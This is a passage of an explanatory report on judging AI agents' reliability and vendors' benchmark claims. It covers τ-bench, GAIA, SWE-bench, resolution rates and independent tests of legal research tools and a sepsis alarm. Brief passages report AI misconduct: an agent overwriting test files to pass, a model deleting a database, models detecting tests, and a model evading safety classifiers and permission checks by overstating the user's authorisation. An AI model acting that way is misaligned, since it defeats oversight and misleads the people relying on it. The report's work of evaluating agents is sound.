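The test for action sequences is more useful because it allows for ordinary variation between runs. It adds the average similarity among runs of the original task to the average similarity among runs of the altered task, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is about zero if the alteration made no difference, even if the agent was already erratic. However, the test compares only tool names, so refunds of $20 and $200 would count as the same action.

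### Rewording the request

Robustness is accuracy under the changed condition divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% when customers phrase things differently scores 0.85. The cap discards chance gains but keeps chance losses, so even an agent unaffected by rewording will tend to score slightly under 1.

The models differed more in how well they handled reworded requests than in how they handled the other disturbances. With rewording, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few ways to handle a request to change a flight, so a slight misreading tends to lead to the same tool calls. An agent searching the open web can keep pursuing the wrong line of research after a similar misreading. Robustness on a narrow support task may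 therefore not carry over to open-ended research.

These results depend on the rewordings keeping the task the same, but some rewordings change it. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In an example from Raj and colleagues, translating a request into another language and back turned "maroon" into "burgundy". The agent passed the original and failed the new version, presumably because the answer key still expected maroon. A buyer who uses this method should have a person read the rewordings before counting any failures.

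### Tool faults and changed formats

Nearly all the models did well when tools failed, and eight of the 15 scored a perfect 1.00. The test was easier than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent would see no errors about 80% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with an outage.

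Changes of format also did little harm in this experiment. Raj and colleagues found much larger effects from more drastic changes. In one, the agent had to fetch a software bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, and Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 25%. Its mix of actions stayed close to the original (0.93), but their order changed a good deal (0.55).

In another test, the agent had to write its answer in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data. Kimi K2 succeeded on 0.1% of tasks. Raj and colleagues blame malformed XML and suspect that the model's training favoured JSON. But in the example log they print, the agent repeatedly called the scaffold's file editor without a required parameter until time ran out, and never wrote the file, which suggests a different cause. Whatever the cause, a buyer would see a working agent start to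 fail almost every task after someone changed an output setting.

### Stated confidence

Calibration has improved more clearly than consistency. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while recent ones, especially Claude models, report confidence closer to their success rates. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group the tasks by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.

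Good calibration alone doesn't help a manager decide which cases to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. A separate score gives the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success. Guessing would score about 0.5. The highest-scoring model gets 0.75, while the most accurate model, which completes 80% of tasks, gets only 0.54.

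For most models on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence cases was hardly better than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to flag their own failures. A vendor who promises that its agent "knows when to escalate" should be able to report how well the agent's confidence identifies its failures on the customer's own kind of task.

The overall score is 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), rather than either measure directly. It rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge. The agent that always says "80%" gets 1 − (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.84, which equals the highest predictability score on the tracker. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a predictability of 0.84 on the benchmark where it was 79.5% accurate, a score it could have matched by giving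 the same well-chosen confidence on every task.

### Broken rules and the overall score

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, the judge checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions customers talked the agent into. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score is 1 − 0.64 × 0.70, or 0.55. Its overall reliability score on the same tasks is 0.70, which leaves out safety and averages only consistency, predictability and robustness.

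Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate barrier to deployment, since rare disasters could be lost in the overall average. But the safety score is also an average, so they can be lost there too. An agent that causes a catastrophe in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in four out of 100. A buyer therefore needs the list of violations, starting with the worst.

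The judge scores the severity of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposing personal data, but the formula counts that band as medium and gives it half the weight of the worst errors. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, yet nine of the 15 models on the tracker have an average weight above the medium weight.

The study's best-known conclusion is that two years of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The different scales complicate this comparison. Claude 3 Haiku fails five out of six tasks and still scores 0.69 for overall reliability, which leaves that score little room to rise. The individual reliability measures are better evidence. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, while outcome consistency and the ability to flag failures improved little. On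 GAIA, Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

### Whether better models make reliability testing redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Some people still argue that reliability needs no separate measurement and that developers should simply build more capable models, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, since current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

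At an average accuracy of 80%, true outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% it must be between 0.96 and 1. So the objection is fairly strong for consistency when accuracy is very high. Pointing to harder benchmarks doesn't really answer it, because questions about a retailer's delivery dates don't get harder when researchers write new tests.

The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. An agent can be 99% accurate on clearly worded benchmark prompts and much less accurate on customers' own wording. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much damage the remaining 1% of errors can do. A buyer with a simple, stable workload and a very accurate agent could reasonably do fewer repeated runs and more testing for unusual wording and harmful errors.

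### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues also repeated each task three times. Their 396 tasks fall into four equal bands, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, with equal shares of software, web research and document processing. They tested ten models in two scaffolds. In the basic scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% in the longer bands. Although they define pass^k, their results tables give only single-attempt success and partial credit, so the study is more informative about the effect of task length than about repeatability.

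Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to scores on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were nearly level on the shortest tasks, at 76% and 75%. On the longest they scored 34% and 55%, a gap well outside the margins of error of about 9 points each. The type of work mattered as much. On the two longer task-length bands combined, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 68% of web research tasks and 12% of software tasks, so an average over both would not show how well it does either kind of work.

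The second scaffold added a notepad where the agent could save observations for later. The notepad didn't raise any model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. It was a simple design that put the notepad's contents back into every prompt, so the result may not apply to better designs. Vendors often sell memory as an improvement, and this result shows why a buyer should test the scaffold the vendor actually ships.

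Some of the study's advice doesn't follow from its data. Khanal and colleagues recommend models whose results vary much more on long tasks than on short ones, because the strongest models had this property. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of shorter tasks and 83.2% of longer ones, and that difference alone makes the variance 2.4 times as large on the longer tasks. The reported ratio is 2.6, so it provides little information beyond the success rates.

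They also recommend splitting a long task into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But every piece has to succeed, and four independent pieces at 92.9% each would all succeed only 74% of the time, which is worse than leaving the task whole. Splitting helps when something checks each piece and repeats the failed ones, so a vendor who offers splitting should explain how the pieces are checked.

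The "meltdowns" that the study reports in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs need similar care. Khanal and colleagues describe a meltdown as incoherent behaviour, such as repeating the same call in a loop. But their detector flags a meltdown roughly when an agent uses four or more different tools in five consecutive steps, so it would miss a loop over one tool and could flag ordinary work on a complicated task. Such false alarms may be why two of the best-performing models had the most meltdowns.

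In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers replaced the three models and now recommend publishing the share of planned runs that finished. Leaving timeouts and crashes out of the count can inflate a vendor's success rate in the same way, so this problem is worth adding to a buyer's checklist.

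### How far the results carry over

Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a vendor's product will probably use another. Audits of the GAIA scaffold found that agents could reach the answers in a file left in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Another fault made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file. These problems, which the team fixed for the final version, show how easily a scaffold can raise or lower a model's score.

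The researchers set temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran on their defaults. Rabanser and colleagues warn that testing at zero may overestimate reliability, because a product may need a higher temperature to perform at its best. Using a model to judge safety adds further errors. With only 26 airline tasks, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% can reach 15 percentage points, so small differences in the tracker's ranking mean very little.

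The paper links three public failures, including Replit's assistant deleting a database, to metrics that could have given early warning. These links are plausible, but the researchers drew them after the failures and didn't test the products involved.

Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents have no fixed set of tasks or conditions to apply that definition to, and offer their scores as a working substitute. A retailer with a written operating boundary has a fixed set of tasks and conditions, so it can estimate the probability directly from its own trials.

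None of these three experiments includes a model released after May 2026. Princeton University's tracker lacks Claude Opus 4.8 and all the models of autumn 2026. Neither vendors nor critics can use the tracker's scores for an older model to judge an agent that runs on one of these missing models. The vendor would have to supply repeated runs of the new version.

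## Vendor-run evaluations and how their numbers are made

Vendors usually publish test results for a new model on the day they release it, before anyone else has had much time to test it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its product page has a table covering 14 tests. The first is FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%.

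A company that builds an agent on Fable 5.2 can quote the 49.1% in its marketing, although the figure measures the model in a test scaffold, not the company's product. Turning a set of tasks into such a figure involves a series of choices, and even a reasonable choice can change the score by more than the gap between rivals.

### Which tests and which tasks

The seller first decides which tests to show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Fable 5.1, lists more than 30 capability tests in its contents, over twice as many as the launch table for Fable 5.2. Two equally good models would each lead on about half of 30 tests, so either seller could publish a table of 14 tests with its own model ahead on all of them. Anthropic didn't do this, since its launch table shows Gemini 4 Carbon leading 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

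The vendor may also use only some of a test's tasks. Fable 5.2's 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use test, is labeled "offline set, partial", so it isn't comparable with a score on the full test. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, each lab's score comes from different tasks, according to a footnote. The 15-point lead over OpenAI could therefore reflect easier tasks.

Benchmark versions also affect whether scores can be compared. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 30.9% on FrontierCode Diamond, and Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0. The tests differ, so these two figures don't show whether the newer model is better.

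### Which product, in which scaffold

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has stronger safeguards that block many requests in biology and cybersecurity or pass them to a less capable model. Mythos relaxes these safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Three scores in the Fable 5.2 column, two in cybersecurity and one in protein design, come from Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels them, but a buyer who reads only the column heading will expect results that Fable can't deliver.

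The safeguards can also interrupt ordinary technical work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. The gap arose because Fable's safeguards switched some runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, so Mythos 5, which is restricted, led it by 4.6 points, and Fable 5, which is on general sale, led it by 0.9. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 on another test, ProgramBench, so a "Fable 5" score there would at least partly measure Opus 4.8.

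GPT-5.5 scored its 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, which is another difference between the products. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, avoid this problem by running every model in the same small scaffold (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). That makes models easier to compare, but not finished agents, which come with their own scaffolds.

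### How much effort and how many attempts

Many models let the user set how much computing they use on a problem. According to Digital Applied, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on FrontierCode Diamond at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. A customer who lowers the setting to save money could get just over a third of the advertised performance. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists five effort levels for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, with the middle one as the default, so a score at maximum effort comes from a setting that customers have to choose themselves.

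Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 uses each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise. The FrontierCode 2.0 scores are marked "Xhigh" for Fable 5.2 and "Medium" for Gemini 4 Carbon. The eight-point gap between the two models could be larger or smaller at equal effort.

More effort doesn't always improve a model's score. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from maximum to high. A vendor that tries several settings and publishes the best result also tends to overstate performance slightly, because the best score is partly luck. If five settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

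Anthropic averaged its June results over five trials, Digital Applied reports, which gives an estimate of pass@1, not the more flattering pass@5.

### Who or what does the grading

AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, shows how much results depend on the grading method. Anthropic's table gives each model two scores on it, a percentage from a rubric and an Elo rating based on which model wins head-to-head comparisons.

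| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher on the rubric than Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, but Opus 5.5 has an Elo rating 189 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the grader would prefer Opus 5.5's work about three times out of four. Opus 5.5 also has a higher Elo rating than Fable 5.2, though it would win only about 52% of their comparisons. Anthropic published both the rubric scores and the Elo ratings, but a seller that published only one of them could choose the measure that favored its preferred model.

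The seller must also decide how to grade a run that the safeguards interrupt. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reports that Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, with Fable 5 given a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. If they intervened on 20% of the tasks, for example, Fable 5 would have succeeded on 21.4% of the rest, and part of the improvement could come from less intrusive safeguards. Whether zero is the right grade depends on the customer's setup. Most Claude applications send a blocked request to an older model, which may finish the job, but customers who connect through Anthropic's programming interface have to set that up themselves.

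### Which runs are missing, and which rivals

Testers often have good reasons for dropping tasks. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* discloses that the research group uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. If an agent solves 400 of the 484, it scores 82.6%, and its score on all 500 would be between 80.0% and 83.2%.

The uncertainty grows quickly with the number of missing tasks. *Veritas* (2026), a project that checks how benchmarks grade, excluded 33 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. For most of the excluded tasks, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the task's tests on the project's computers. An agent that solved 80% of the remaining 33 could score anywhere from 40% to 90% on the full set.

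According to the September system card, Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and runs some of the tests itself. One advantage of copying scores is that a rival has a strong incentive to find good settings for its own model. But the copied scores come from different scaffolds and effort levels, and some are missing. In the table for Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 tests. GPT-6 Astra has none on four, including CyScenarioBench, where OpenAI's score belongs to a different model, GPT-6 Cyber. The best score in a row means little if the only other models with scores are the seller's older ones.

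### Tests that give wrong grades

A carefully run test still misleads if its tasks or grader are faulty. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

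Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies would pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%. In the tasks the empty agent passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, refuses and leaves the database unchanged. The grader passes the empty agent because it also leaves the database unchanged. Running more trials wouldn't expose the problem, because the empty agent does the same thing every time. Its pass^8, the share of tasks passed in all eight trials, is also 38%.

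About 2% of the airline tasks had another flaw. The grader only checked for a certain piece of text in the agent's reply, so an agent would pass even if it recited the entire database, which an airline would regard as a serious data breach.

These free points are easy to detect by running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score next to the others. The check is still worth making on newer versions, since *Veritas* found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor, whose reference solution makes no change to the database. A do-nothing agent will pass these too unless the grader checks something else, such as what the agent told the customer.

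The same benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which leaves the 26 that Rabanser and colleagues used. Kirgis and colleagues later counted 25, before they learned of the earlier work. The expected answer conflicted with the written policy in nine tasks, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions in eight, and the database or grading had errors in eight. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and especially for ones that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They gave two language models the full record of each run without its grade, asked whether the run deserved to pass, and checked every task by hand.

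Excluding the 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so the improvement comes almost entirely from removing tasks that no agent could pass reliably. Searching for tasks that agents fail will mostly turn up errors that lower scores, so it's a poor way to find the kind of error Zhu and colleagues found, which gives agents credit they didn't earn. A cleaned task list may therefore still include some tasks that inflate scores.

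A vendor reporting 40% and a rival reporting 21% might therefore be selling equally good agents. Other reliability measures shift as well. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from Princeton University, reports that safety and predictability scores improved for almost every model on the cleaned tasks.

Other benchmarks had errors at least as large. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when websites changed their design, and one agent's score on that part came out 28 points too low.

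That study dates from July 2025, and several of these benchmarks have since had new versions. Newer tests are not necessarily sound. *Veritas* found that the official tests for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 pass some solutions known to be faulty. Anthropic's launch table includes Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, on which Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%.

### Answers in the training data

A model may also have seen the answers before the test. In February 2026, OpenAI gave this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard benchmark in model launches. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports and fixes in open-source Python projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates that software engineers had reviewed.

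OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required function names or features that the instructions never mentioned.

The benchmark has about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the total. An agent that knew only what the instructions told it would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. At that level, further gains could easily come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the full benchmark. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, such as the name of a parameter that the hidden tests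 required but the instructions didn't.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three had clearly been trained on some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly from a fragment of the bug report, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both a task and its solution when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this earlier exposure added to each model's score, so nobody can correct an old score for it.

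OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers' count is right, an agent with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which would explain part of this. In other cases the agent may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. OpenAI found signs of memorisation in this benchmark too, but far fewer than in the earlier one.

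When a vendor quotes a support agent's score on a public benchmark, the model may have seen the test material in training, because the tasks and often the answers are online. A buyer's own unpublished tickets are much safer test material. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### What counts as resolved

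Customer-service vendors prefer to quote resolution rates from live conversations. Live conversations avoid the problem of memorised answers, but they have no answer key, so the vendor has to define success. Intercom's definition includes customers who leave silently. It depends on what the customer did, so a program can apply it to millions of conversations. Fini counts only problems solved end to end, so a person or another model has to judge whether the agent solved the problem.

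Neither rule is obviously wrong, because many satisfied customers leave the chat without saying so, and so do customers who give up and phone instead. Intercom deducts customers who return to the same conversation, but it would presumably miss those who open a new chat or dispute the charge with a bank.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In 460, the customer leaves without saying anything. The other 240 go to staff or remain unsolved. These numbers are invented, but the first two groups add up to 76%, the average resolution rate that Intercom advertises for Fin.

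| Treatment of customers who leave silently | Calculation | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as resolved | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Count none of them as resolved | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Leave them out altogether | 300 / 540 | 56% |
| Count the 70% who say in a follow-up survey that they got what they needed | 622 / 1,000 | 62% |

The 30% figure is too harsh because it counts every silent customer as a failure. The 56% figure is accurate only if silent customers did as well as the others, which nobody has checked. The survey gives the best estimate and doesn't have to be large. If 200 randomly chosen silent customers all answer, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 3 percentage points. A low response rate would be a bigger problem than a small sample, because the people who reply may not be typical.

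The definition also affects the bill. At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution, the retailer would pay about $752 under the first rule and $297 under the second.

Vendors can also choose which conversations go into the denominator. If the retailer sends only 60% of its conversations to the agent, a 76% resolution rate on those means the agent resolves about 46% of all conversations, which is the figure a manager needs to plan staffing. Staff handle the remaining 54%, which are probably harder than average.

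### The case for vendors' own tests

Despite these problems, vendors can run tests that nobody else can, because they have the training data, versions of the model without safeguards, and records of how their own staff use it. For the September system card, Anthropic ran most evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for some. By monitoring internal use, it caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 10,000 trials.

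Vendors can also test before release, when there is still time to fix a problem or warn customers, and they do publish unfavourable results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which should worry anyone who plans to let an agent issue refunds.

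A vendor's unfavourable result about its own product is more credible than a favourable one, because the vendor has no commercial reason to invent it. OpenAI's two audits deserve similar credit, since they undermined scores for its own models and a recommendation it had made to the industry. But publishing some bad results doesn't prove that a vendor has published all of them.

Sellers of agents often disclose much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. A buyer who relies on public documents will therefore usually have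 no safety results to check. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, since a developer may test its product thoroughly and keep the results private. It also contains little about accuracy claims.

### What a reader needs to recompute a score

Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to publish their tasks and testing software, statistical uncertainty, known flaws and the scores of simple baselines. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs of what the agent did. In their own work on τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the logs showed that customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini.

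For a vendor's score, the following disclosures would be enough to redo the arithmetic and test how much each choice affected it.

| Disclosure | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| One row for every planned run, with the task's ID, result, cost and the reason for any missing result | Recompute pass@1 and pass^k, add margins of error, and count missing runs as failures |
| The benchmark version and the full list of tasks | Remove tasks with known errors and compare products on the same ones |
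| The model version, safeguards, scaffold, effort setting and limits on time and spending | See whether the tested product is the one on sale, and what the score costs |
| The grader's instructions, with a sample that people have also graded | Estimate how often the grader is wrong, and in which direction |
| The source and settings of every rival's score | Discard comparisons between unequal settings |
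| The score of an agent that does nothing | See how many points are free |
| A list of every test the vendor ran | Check whether the published tests are a flattering selection |

The file in the first row is the most useful and probably the easiest to provide, because the vendor needs it to calculate its own headline figure. For a support agent, it would have one line per conversation and record whether the customer confirmed that the problem was solved, left silently, came back or went to staff. Any buyer could then calculate the resolution rate under its own definition.

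Vendors can reasonably object to publishing everything, because logs can contain trade secrets and customers' personal data, and published tasks can end up in the next model's training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. The results file is easier to publish because it can identify each task or conversation by number alone, without revealing the questions or the customers.

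## Independent tests of products against their makers' claims

A buyer who can't get a vendor's results file can look for an independent test, one run by someone the vendor neither controls nor pays. Regulators use such tests too, as they did against Workado's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. An independent test is most useful when the vendor has promised something definite. Two older cases, involving a product that answers lawyers' questions and one that warns hospital staff, show how makers respond to bad results. Neither product is an agent, but vendors of agents make similar promises and raise similar objections.

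### Legal research sold as hallucination-free

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States, and both marketed their AI assistants as a solution to language models making up law. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on its own trusted content, and one of its executives said the remaining rate was "nearly zero". The assistants search a legal database and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes the answer.

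Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to these tools. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, 70 concerned points that vary by jurisdiction or had changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick questions the tools had got wrong. They typed each question into the product's chat interface and graded the answers by hand. An extra grader, who had only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

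An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if it was a refusal or cited no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

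With 202 questions, the margins of error on the hallucination rates are 5 to 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain how far the rates are from "nearly zero". A tool can keep its hallucination rate down by answering very little, so the last column excludes incomplete answers. Ask Practical Law AI has about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI when incomplete answers are counted, but a higher rate when they are excluded.

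LexisNexis had a narrower defence. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. The link worked, so the answer did not break the promise about "linked legal citations". The company later wrote that its promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could satisfy this reading by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. Their results therefore contradict what most lawyers would take the advertisement to mean, but not its literal wording. A buyer can avoid this argument by getting the seller's definition of a hallucination in writing before the test.

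Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's assistant three times, so the only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection of in-house articles. The company granted access after those results came out, and Westlaw's assistant hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools. Thomson Reuters responded that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. Both results could be right if customers ask easier questions than the study did. But trick questions don't explain the gap, because the tools did best on questions with false premises and worse on questions that resemble everyday practice.

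Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote at Westlaw's length, about 26% of its answers would contain a hallucination. Length could therefore account for roughly half the difference between their hallucination rates, though a lawyer has to check the whole answer either way.

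### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Epic, whose software manages patient records at hundreds of US hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

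Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that hospitals tune the model before using it. The objection is fair about false alarms, which a higher threshold would reduce. But a higher threshold could only increase the share of missed cases, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

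Michigan's result didn't hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model could therefore perform within Epic's own range at some hospitals, and a hospital that relied on either Epic's figure or Michigan's could have badly misjudged how well the model worked for its own patients.

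Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own data, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That is a big improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms.

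Many sepsis alerts are false because sepsis is uncommon. In Michigan, about 7% of hospital stays involved it. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. In 1,000 stays, it would catch 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis and flag about 140 without it, so only 29% of its alerts would be correct. An agent that flags suspicious refunds for staff would have the same problem if few refunds were fraudulent. Its seller should report how many flags were correct as well as how many frauds it caught.

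### From Devin to the Remote Labor Index

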